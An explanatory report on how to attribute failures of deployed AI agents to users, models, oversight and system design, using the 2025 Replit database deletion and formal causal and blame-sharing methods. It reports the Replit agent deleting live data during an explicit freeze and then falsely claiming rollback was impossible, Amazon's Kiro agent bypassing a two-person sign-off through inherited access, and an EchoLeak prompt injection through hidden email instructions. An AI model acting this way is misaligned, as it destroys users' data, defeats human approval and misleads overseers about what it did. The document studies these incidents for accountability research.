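# Attributing Failures of Deployed AI Systems to Users, Models and Human Oversight

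## What are the possible causes when a deployed AI system fails?

Companies now let AI systems act on customers' files, accounts and databases, and some of those actions do damage. An incident is an event in which the use or behaviour of a deployed AI system led to harm, or nearly did. An attribution is a claim about which factor caused the failure, or how much each factor contributed. A misattribution names a factor that did not cause the failure, or leaves out one that did. Most public incidents support more than one attribution, and a widely reported case from July 2025 shows why.

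### The Replit deletion

Replit is a browser-based service for building software. Customers describe what they want in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it, which programmers call vibe coding. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or running database commands. According to The Stack, Replit's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, tried the service that month and posted about it almost daily.

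By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a code and action freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the directive: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". During the freeze the agent ran commands that deleted the live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. SaaStr's account, published soon afterwards, identifies the agent's direct access to production data during development work as the biggest problem. Development and the live site used the same database. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback (restoring an earlier state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked.

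Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X on 20 July that the agent had "deleted data from the production database", which was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit was separating development from production databases, pointed to its one-click restore, and promised a planning mode in which the agent could not change code. NDTV reproduces the post but itself refers to a deleted "code base", so reports differ on what was deleted. They also differ on how much was at stake. SaaStr describes live business data, while The Stack considered "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project.

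### Three explanations of the same event

User adaptation is a change in how people use a system after release. Lemkin's posts show this happening in about a week. On 12 July he described a prototype he had built in a few hours. By 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. He had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan in three and a half days, and he expected to spend $8,000 a month. Tom's Hardware reports that by day eight he already knew the agent was prone to rogue changes and made-up data. One could therefore attribute the loss to a user coming to rely on the product faster than its record justified. Replit encouraged this reliance by advertising "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoting the story of a customer with no coding skills. The reliance continued after the failure, and in 2026 SaaStr described itself as a company of 3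 humans and more than 21 AI agents.

That is non-adversarial user adaptation, in which people rely on a system more heavily or use it for new tasks. Nobody attacked the agent, so there was no adversarial adaptation here, in which people learn to make a system do what its developer forbids.

A model limit is a missing ability, a wrong assumption or a bad disposition in the trained model. The agent broke an explicit order, which is how most headlines described the incident. But calling this a model limit doesn't identify which shortcoming caused it. The model may have lost track of an instruction over a long session, taken empty query results to mean that the database held nothing worth keeping, or prioritized finishing the task over following the order. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said that it saw empty results and "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence,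 because a language model asked for its reasons after the fact will produce a plausible text whether or not the text describes what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts is not always faithful to the process behind its output.

The false statement about the rollback has the same ambiguity. SaaStr calls it deception, but also complains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without that documentation, an agent could get the answer wrong even if it had no tendency to deceive.

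An oversight breakdown is a failure of the people or procedures meant to catch and correct the system's errors. Nobody had to approve the destructive commands before they ran. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and Lemkin wrote on 20 July that Replit offered no way to enforce one. Checking also failed after the deletion. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start documentation described rollback as covering database changes, so a user who had read it would have had reason to doubt the agent. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim, though "the same things would have happened". If he is right, closer checking by him would have shortened the aftermath without preventing the deletion. The cause of the harm then depends on whether the harm in question is the lost database or the time he spent believing it was gone for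 good.

### The surrounding system

All three explanations leave out the shared database. The fault lay in the product's design, and Lemkin was not its only customer. Replit's blog stated, in a passage carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, that until the change its apps "used a single database for both development and live customer data". The database belongs to the surrounding system, which is everything between the model and the world: prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and serving software. An investigator who considers only users, models and overseers has to blame one of them for the shared database. The investigator could argue that Lemkin should have found out about it, that the model should have checked where its commands would take effect, or that a supervisor should have noticed.

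Replit's repairs fall into several categories. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, which is a change to the surrounding system. On 1 August 2025, Replit gave the agent access to the company's documentation (Replit, 2025). This also changed the surrounding system, but it addressed what had looked like a model limit. Plan mode, which appears in Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025) release notes, helps oversight by letting users discuss work before the agent changes anything. These repairs don't establish what caused the failure, because a company can sensibly close every gap it finds after an incident without knowing which ones mattered.

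Evidence from other incidents also favours treating configuration as a separate fourth category. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. They concluded that what a user can know, see, stop or undo depends on the agent's configuration as well as the model. All 12 kinds occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the agent worked on its own. The evidence is observational because they compared reports and did not vary the configuration of a single system.

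Ezell and colleagues divide the causes differently. They treat an incident as a chain in which system factors (training, system prompt, the code around the model) and contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent meets) lead to a "cognitive error", an observable flaw in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. They allow that a factor can fall under two headings and advise choosing the one that best points to a remedy. That is practical, but it lets the choice of remedy shape the diagnosis. None of their three headings is for human supervision, which is a serious omission for a question about users, models and overseers. The aviation scheme they cite as a model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has a whole level called "unsafe supervision".

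It is useful to keep the categories apart because they need different remedies. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, noting that the same deletion might result from carelessness in the model, overly broad permissions or a task that the agent misread. They then rebuilt the incident offline to test the shared-database explanation.

### When the user is also the overseer

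The user of an AI agent is often also its overseer, although the two terms suggest different people. In the more autonomous cases among the 695 incidents, the user's role had narrowed to delegating the task, approving what the agent proposed, or observing what it had done. Approving and observing are both forms of supervision. Lemkin, for example, chose the task, supplied the data, declared the freeze and then watched for violations of it.

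His growing reliance on the agent can therefore count as user adaptation, because he entrusted more to it, or as an oversight breakdown, because he checked less of what it did. It helps to classify each act instead of the person. He was acting as a user when he decided to build on live data, and as an overseer when he mistakenly accepted the agent's word about the rollback.

In a 2025 incident at Amazon, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues also describe, the roles were more separate. Amazon required two people to sign off on production changes. Its Kiro agent, working on a bug fix, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The sign-off procedure failed because of a permission in the surrounding system, and the customers who lost the service had never interacted with the agent.

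### Cause, blame and liability

Arguments about the Replit case tend to run three questions together: what caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, and who must pay.

The causal question asks what would have happened otherwise. Researchers put it in terms of an intervention, which means deliberately setting one factor while holding the others fixed, and write it do(X). The shared database was a cause of the deletion if

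P(deletion | do(shared database)) > P(deletion | do(separate databases)).

The test compares probabilities because the same model can act differently on the same input. Several factors can pass the test at once, since a failure can depend on all of them together. The live records would probably have survived if the databases had been separate, if the model had obeyed the freeze, if destructive commands had required a person's approval, or if Lemkin had kept real data out of the project.

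Blame depends not only on what a person caused but also on what they knew or should have known, what they could have done, and what they owed to others. In its account, SaaStr considers whether it was at fault and says it had never occurred to the team that the databases were one. If that ignorance was reasonable, Lemkin deserves little blame for using live data, even though doing so helped cause the failure. The moral case against Replit is stronger because it designed the arrangement and sold it to people who could not be expected to ask about it. That case would be just as strong if Replit and Lemkin had contributed equally to the failure. The agent's message that the deletion was "a catastrophic failure on my part" reads like an admission, but it is model output and does not settle what caused the deletion or who is to blame. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the company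 as a harmed party, which does not settle these questions either, because a harmed party can still have contributed to the harm.

Law and contract determine who must pay. Some legal systems hold the maker of a defective product liable without proof of fault, and a person who behaves badly may owe nothing. Masad promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" in the same sentence in which he promised a postmortem to determine what had happened. He decided to pay before the inquiry, so the refund was not a finding about cause.

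### What evidence remains after a failure

Only the causal question yields to technical evidence alone, and that evidence rarely sits in one place. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigators by what they can reach. The developer of a model holds its weights and training data (white-box access). A company that builds a product on someone else's model holds the logs, prompts and tool records (grey-box). An outsider such as a regulator often starts with nothing but inputs and outputs (black-box). Applied to a case like Replit's, the main items are these:

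| Evidence | What it could settle | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Trace: the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls in one run | Which command deleted the data, and what the agent had just read | The company running the agent; the user sees part of it |
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the model that failed | The model's developer and the company running the agent |
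| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Whether those instructions conflicted with the freeze | The company running the agent |
| Permissions and credentials | Whether the agent could reach live data, and who allowed it | The company running the agent, sometimes its customer |
| Review records: approvals, alerts, overrides | Whether anyone had a real chance to stop the action | Whoever supervises the agent |
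| Training data and weights | Whether training produced the behaviour | The model's developer |

Much of this evidence is lost over time. The full text in the model's context when it acted is usually lost once the request ends unless someone logged it, and a provider may update or retire the model before an inquiry begins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the longest-lasting evidence, the weights and training data, is also the hardest for the injured party to obtain. Retention periods also vary. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers could arrange for no storage. The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) stresses that this applies only to logs under the company's control. A general coding assistant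 probably doesn't count as high-risk, in which case the six-month minimum wouldn't apply to it.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends records that link each action to the request that started it, the permission it used, the data it touched and any check or escalation that followed. Where several agents or companies are involved, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates them responsible for keeping the records coherent. But that operator may itself be under suspicion. *HANSARD* (2026) warns that "the record is produced by the suspects" and proposes a design for tamper-resistant records of multi-agent systems.

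In the Replit case, the public has Lemkin's posts and screenshots, the company's statement and the agent's own messages. As The Stack observed, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and without them even the best-known detail of the story is unclear. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change code during the freeze. In The Register's report, the remark about eleven warnings follows a different complaint, that the agent had filled a 4,000-record database with fictional people. The trace would show which instruction the agent received and how long before the deletion.

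## Can blame be divided into percentages?

The Replit deletion probably had more than one cause. Anyone deciding what to repair, or who should pay, will want to know how much of the loss to attribute to each. Several methods produce such numbers, but they measure different things, and with most of them the numbers need not add up to 100%.

### Where the but-for test breaks down

Causal reasoning in law and philosophy often starts from the but-for test, an idea at least as old as David Hume, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test works well when a failure needed every one of its causes, but it gives the wrong answer when two causes were each enough alone. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives the example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would burn down the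 whole forest, so taking away one would not have prevented the fire, and under the test neither arsonist caused it.

Failed safeguards raise the same problem. Suppose a reviewer approves an agent's deletion command without reading it, and the "reject" button was broken anyway. The reviewer can argue that rejecting the command would have changed nothing, and the engineer responsible for the button can argue that nobody pressed it. Both are right, so under the test neither failure caused the deletion.

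Timing is another difficulty. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Most people would say Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test under altered circumstances, with limits on what one may alter. They describe a situation by a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. An event is then an "actual cause" of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

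1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of setting other variables under which changing the event would have changed the outcome. These settings must not disturb the process that really led to the outcome. As long as the event stays as it was, the outcome must still occur under all or some of the new settings, even if one puts any of the variables in that process back to their actual values.
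3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, lighting a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire.

If the second match had never been lit, the fire would have depended on the first. With the first match lit, the forest burns even without the second, so the second condition holds and the first arsonist is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second arsonist. It also applies to the reviewer and the broken button, because if the button had worked, the outcome would have depended on the careless approval.

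In the rock-throwing case, which throws count as causes depends on the variables in the model. Both throws are causes if the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle shattered, but only Suzy's is if it also includes whose rock hit the bottle. To single out one of two rival causes, an investigator therefore needs evidence that would have been different if the other had been the cause. Halpern and Pearl give the example of the side from which a bullet entered the victim. If two agents had both issued a delete command, the equivalent might be a log entry showing which command removed the data.

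The definition therefore identifies causes only relative to a model. Halpern and Pearl imagine a hospital where the doctor assigned to Billy forgets to give him his medicine. If the model has variables for the 99 other doctors who also didn't give it to him, their omissions are causes too. Halpern and Pearl regard this as "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it shifts the argument to which model represents the situation better. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that this makes judgments of actual causation subjective. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a later refinement that takes account of what is normal or typical, which could help to distinguish the assigned doctor's lapse from the inaction of the other 99.

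### Degrees of responsibility

Under this definition, an event either is a cause or is not. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, adds degrees of responsibility. A cause's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1. The careless approval and the broken button each get 1/2. These degrees are not shares of a whole, since those of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6.

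Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected, given what the person knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none knows which one has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing its side effects has no blame if judged by what he knew, but a great deal if judged by what he should have known, and the formula does not determine which to use. The definition also leaves out the person's intentions and alternatives, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgment.

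*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments in which the scale predicted people's attributions of responsibility more accurately than a simple counterfactual model did. This is evidence about human judgment, and people may misjudge responsibility.

### Three faults and a wiped database

AI agents don't fail every time the conditions for failure are present, so an investigator often has to work with failure rates. In a hypothetical example, an agent can wipe a database, and three faults matter: the user makes a careless request (U), the model does not check its target (M), and the reviewer does not look (O).

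| Faults present | Runs that end in a wipe |
|---|---|
| None, U alone or O alone | 0% |
| M alone | 2% |
| U and O | 2% |
| U and M | 4% |
| M and O | 10% |
| U, M and O | 40% |

Out of 100 runs with all three faults, 40 end in a wipe. A careful request would reduce that to 10, preventing 75% of the harm. A model that checked its target would reduce it to 2, preventing 95%, and a reviewer who looked would reduce it to 4, preventing 90%.

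Under certain assumptions, these percentages are also what Pearl calls probabilities of necessity. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the factor, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the factor would have produced the outcome, in a case where both were absent. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how to estimate them from data. Writing y for the wipe, x for the careless request and x′ for a careful one, with the other two faults present throughout:

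PN = [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 75%

PS = [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / [1 − P(y | x′)] = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 33%

So the careless request was probably necessary for any given wipe. But in a run that had ended safely with a careful request, making the request careless would lead to a wipe only a third of the time. Investigators of past incidents mostly need the probability that the careless request was necessary, while someone predicting how careless users would affect a system that has so far been safe needs the probability that a careless request would lead to a wipe.

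Both formulas rest on two assumptions. The first is that nothing else makes both the fault and the harm more likely (no confounding). This would fail if users wrote careless requests mainly in emergencies, when they were also asking for riskier work. The second is that the fault never prevents harm (monotonicity). This would fail if a vague request sometimes made the agent stop and ask a question. Without monotonicity, 75% is only a lower bound, and the true probability of necessity could be as high as 100%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another can narrow such bounds.

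### Why the fractions add up to 260%

The three fractions, 75%, 95% and 90%, add up to 260% because they count many of the same wipes more than once. If the faults never prevent harm, then 30 of the 40 wipes needed the careless request, 38 needed the unchecked target and 36 needed the absent reviewer. These counts total 104, an average of 2.6 faults per wipe. At least 26 of the 40 wipes needed all three faults, and each of those is counted in full under every fault.

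Epidemiologists have known for decades that the percentages of a disease attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Kenneth Rothman's model treats a disease as the result of a "sufficient cause", a complete set of conditions that together make it inevitable. Each condition is a "component cause", and removing any one of them prevents that case. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give an example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. The rate would be 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of the cases and drinking for 67%, which add up to more than 100% because some cases needed both. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such fractions has no upper limit. *The causal pie model* gives Rothman's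 example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Each of the five is fully necessary, so together they add up to "500% causality".

Researchers have nevertheless been slow to give up totals near 100%. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, discusses a famous 1981 table by Richard Doll and Richard Peto of the causes of cancer deaths, in which the best estimates added up to 97%. Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, but gave the total as "200 or more" and noted that the earlier sum was a coincidence. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* still describes a debate about whether the fractions in one model may add up to more than 100%.

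The apparent main cause can also depend on which factors vary. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which some fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain and feeds it different kinds of corn, blames the diet. Similarly, a company that runs a single model for thousands of customers will see failures vary by customer and may conclude that the customers are the problem.

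### The Shapley value

There is a standard way to obtain shares that do add up. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. Here the participants are the faults, and v(S) is the rate of harm when the set of faults S is present. With n faults in the full set N, the share of fault i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

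where the sum runs over every set S of faults that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of faults in S. This amounts to introducing the faults one at a time, noting how much each adds to the rate of harm, and averaging over all possible orders. Three faults have six orders:

| Order of introduction | U adds | M adds | O adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, M, O | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| U, O, M | 0 | 38 | 2 |
| M, U, O | 2 | 2 | 36 |
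| M, O, U | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| O, U, M | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| O, M, U | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Average (percentage points) | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| Share of the 40 points | 27% | 39% | 34% |

The shares add up to exactly 40 because every row starts at 0 and ends at 40. More formally, the Shapley value is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole, faults that contribute equally get equal shares, and a fault's share depends only on what it adds to each combination and never falls when those additions rise. Anyone who uses the method imposes the first condition, which game theorists call efficiency, from the start, so we learn nothing about the failure from the shares adding up to 100%.

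The method also needs a rate of harm for every combination of faults, including those nobody has observed. Three faults have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. One can estimate the missing rates for a recorded agent run by rerunning it, as Shah (2026) does in *Causal Agent Replay*.

The objection from epidemiology is to the division itself. Rothman and Greenland write that there is no reasonable way to allocate part of the causation of yellow shanks to genes and part to environment. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's argument that such partitions are meaningless when several factors act together. These critics were not writing about the Shapley value, but the example shows why their argument applies to it. Of the 40 points of harm, 14 appear with one or two faults, and the other 26 appear only when all three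 are present. The method's rule divides those 26 points equally among the faults, although no measurement showed that they contributed equally.

One can avoid dividing harm among individual faults by attributing it to combinations of causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this by giving whole classes of sufficient causes weights that add up to 100%. Shares for individual faults can still be useful as a convention for deciding how much each party pays, like a jury's percentages of fault, provided that everyone understands them that way.

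### Changing the baseline or the list of factors

The Shapley shares also depend on what the analyst chooses to count as "no fault" and which factors they choose to list before calculating anything. The table below changes only those two choices and keeps the harm at 40% when every fault is present.

| Decision | User | Model | Reviewer | Shared database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 26.7% | 39.2% | 34.2% | not listed |
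| A faultless reviewer checks half of the runs | 33.3% | 49.6% | 17.1% | not listed |
| Careless requests are taken for granted | not listed | 52.5% | 47.5% | not listed |
| The shared database is listed as a fourth fault | 19.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% | 28.8% |

In the second row, the company decides that nobody can review everything and that checking a random half is good enough. The baseline then includes some harm that a full review would have prevented, and the reviewer's share falls by half. In the third row, the service sells to beginners and treats careless requests as normal. In the last row, a wipe is possible only because development and live data share a database, as they did at Replit. The largest share then goes to a factor missing from the original list.

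In all four versions, a model that checked its target would have prevented 95% of the wipes, but the model's Shapley share ranges from 27.1% to 52.5%. The fraction of wipes that a repair would prevent is more stable, although it also depends on definitions. Levine points out that a broader definition of the exposure can inflate this kind of fraction, so that being over 15 would "account for" 100% of breast cancer. She also argues that the fraction means little unless someone specifies an intervention, because reducing obesity through diet would affect mortality differently from reducing it through liposuction. Similarly, retraining a model to check its target might prevent a different number of wipes than adding a software check in front of it.

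### Measuring a reviewer's influence

A separate line of work measures how much a person contributes to the decisions of an automated system. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that the 1/(N + 1) scale describes one known set of actions in a world without chance. A designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average. Their measure is

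Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the system's final action, Y is the automation's output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once one knows the automation's output. If the person always follows the automation, nothing remains and responsibility is 0. If the final action has no connection with the automation's output, responsibility is 1.

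Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. When the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling them apart, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as good, the operator's responsibility is close to zero. The operator's responsibility is between 40% and 60% when both are equally good, and between 60% and 80% when both are equally poor. It also rises if the operator and the designers weigh errors very differently, because the operator then has reason to distrust the recommendations. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since the human may make the final decision but have very little effect on the outcome.

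These figures assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the automation is, and a system that does not change over time. A later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), therefore compared the model's predictions with people's observed contributions and their own sense of responsibility.

The measure has a more basic limitation for attributing failures, because it captures only the influence that the reviewer had. A reviewer who approves everything without looking gets a responsibility of 0, although looking would have prevented 90% of the wipes in the three-fault example. The but-for comparison captures the influence that the reviewer could have had. A high score is not a sign of good oversight either, because a reviewer who ignored the agent and decided every case by tossing a coin would score 100%.

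### Blame among several decision-makers

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that work together over a series of decisions. The quantity they divide is the gap between the best average result the agents could have achieved together and the result of their actual behaviour. They ask which properties a fair division should have, including these four:

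- **Efficiency:** the blame adds up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally to the gap get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** an agent gets no blame if correcting its behaviour would never help, whatever the others did.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent does not get more blame for switching to behaviour that produces an equal or better result while the others stay the same.

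Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have all four properties. The Shapley value has the first three, so it must lack the last. They demonstrate this in a simulation that resembles human oversight. One agent steers through a grid where some squares are dangerous or carry a penalty, and a second can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans its interventions using an estimate of how the first behaves. It performs best when that estimate is correct, but some incorrect estimates lead to less Shapley blame. This happens because the Shapley value also depends on how the overseer would have performed with a corrected partner, a situation it never faced. An overseer whose pay depended on this score would have a reason to supervise less well.

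Giving up efficiency removes the conflict, but the total blame may then no longer equal the harm. One alternative assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement from correcting that agent alone. In the three-fault example, that gives 30, 38 and 36 points, or 104 points of blame for 40 points of harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose another method, average participation, which never assigns more blame than there is harm and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. In the same example, it gives the user about 11.8 points, the model 13.0 and the reviewer 12.6, leaving 2.6 points unassigned.

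They also propose that an investigator's uncertainty about how the agents behaved should never increase anyone's blame. They name this rule after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, methods that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty. This work concerns average performance. A follow-up, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), examines specific events within a single run, which is closer to what an incident investigator has to explain.

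## How do incident databases record causes, and do the coders agree?

The methods above need failure rates from many runs or a causal model of one event, and outsiders rarely have either. For most public incidents, the only record of a cause is a database label that someone chose after reading news reports.

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). The other major open collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, held 2,249 records in June 2026, when Wang and colleagues drew their 695 agent incidents from the two collections.

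Researchers sort such records with a coding scheme, a fixed set of categories with rules for applying them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes schemes that classify why an incident happened from schemes that classify the harm it did. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes both kinds. The database's editors host several schemes because they assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

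### What the main schemes record

Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and sorts incidents by six "mechanisms of harm". Three involve an intention to harm:

- **Harm by design:** the developer built the system for a harmful purpose.
- **AI misuse:** a user turned the system to harm against the developer's intentions.
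- **Attacks on AI systems:** a cyberattack made the system behave harmfully or stop working.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failure:** the system made an error, malfunctioned, got worse over time or produced biased output.
- **Failure of human oversight:** a person working with the system did not catch or overrule its mistake.
- **Integration harm:** the system worked as intended but did damage in the setting where someone deployed it. Hoffmann's examples include a Starbucks scheduling tool that matched shifts to expected customer numbers and left staff with unpredictable hours and pay.

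Hoffmann derived these mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied, then applied them to a random sample of 200 from the database. AI failure was the most common, with 89 incidents. In 48 others, Hoffmann could not tell from the reports whether someone had built a model to cause harm (harm by design) or abused an existing one (misuse). The counts do not add up to 200 because one incident can involve several mechanisms.

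Hoffmann concludes from the 89 incidents coded as "AI failure" that organisations keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve. That may be right, but the figure does not mean that model limits caused 45% of the incidents, because "AI failure" covers almost any wrong output, including one caused by a bad data source or a misconfigured tool. The coding rules also affect the totals. When it was unclear whether a developer or deployer had meant to cause harm, Hoffmann assumed they had not, which moves doubtful cases from "harm by design" to "integration harm".

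The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme focuses on technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed it for incidents whose reports contain little technical detail. A coder starts with the system's goal, which the reports nearly always state. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to infer which methods the system probably used and, from those, what probably went wrong. The coder marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain, or "potential" if it is more likely than average.

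The worked example is a Facebook post in which a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The news reports made the system's goal, translation, clear, and one mentioned neural networks. The two failure causes, "distributional bias" (a skew in the training data) and "limited training data", came partly from experts' general knowledge of how translation systems fail.

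Inferring a cause from precedents is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it carries old guesses into new records. Once coders have attributed several translation errors to skewed data, the next coder finds those labels among the precedents. A later count showing that skewed data causes most translation errors would partly count the same guess several times.

Pittaras and McGregor report that 51% of the labels in the first 41 incidents were only "potential" rather than "known", although the coders were researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise. Each incident had on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. If all the goal labels were "known", about 61% of the method and cause labels were only "potential".

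The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository is much coarser. It classifies each incident by whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the cause arose before or after deployment. Each of these three factors has three options, including "other", so there are 27 possible combinations. The repository's compilers made the taxonomy to organise published descriptions of AI risks, and others later applied it to incidents.

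Ezell and colleagues drew on accident investigation for the categories described earlier, which were system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. One forerunner, aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and unsafe acts. A pilot's mistake is an unsafe act, but under the scheme, investigators should also look for causes at the other three levels.

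Ezell and colleagues also list the evidence needed to identify each kind of factor. System documentation and change logs help identify system factors, while records of tool use help identify contextual factors. A model's written reasoning can help with all three kinds. Without this evidence, the scheme can only produce hypotheses about causes. One of their cases is EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending an email with hidden instructions. The researchers could not determine from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

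### The Replit case under each scheme

The table below applies these schemes to the Replit deletion. The last row is Wang and colleagues' own coding, and the others are illustrative.

| Scheme | Possible coding of the deletion | Place for the shared database |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's six mechanisms | AI failure; failure of human oversight | Within "AI failure", if anywhere |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: writing software (known). Method: language model (known). Failure: losing track of an instruction (potential) | A new failure label, marked "known" |
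| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, unintentional, pre-deployment |
| System, contextual and cognitive factors | Cognitive error: drawing a conclusion from too little information | Contextual factor: more access than the task needed |
| Wang and colleagues' 12 breakdowns | Insufficient control, at high autonomy | None |

The MIT row contains two correct answers, one describing the agent's commands and the other describing Replit's earlier design decision. Both causes pass the but-for test, but a coder who may enter only one answer has to choose between them, and readers of the database see only the cause the coder chose.

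Each scheme also has gaps. CSET's has a category for human oversight, but the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme covers only technical causes, and Ezell and colleagues have no heading for supervision. The schemes are weakest on users who adapt to a system without meaning harm. Hoffmann counts a user's behaviour as misuse only if the user meant harm, and excludes slow effects such as overreliance on AI in education because they rarely show up as separate incidents. Wang and colleagues do have a category for unhealthy dependency on an agent, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's reporting framework lists overreliance as a cause. A scheme without such a category will record no failures from growing reliance, however many there were.

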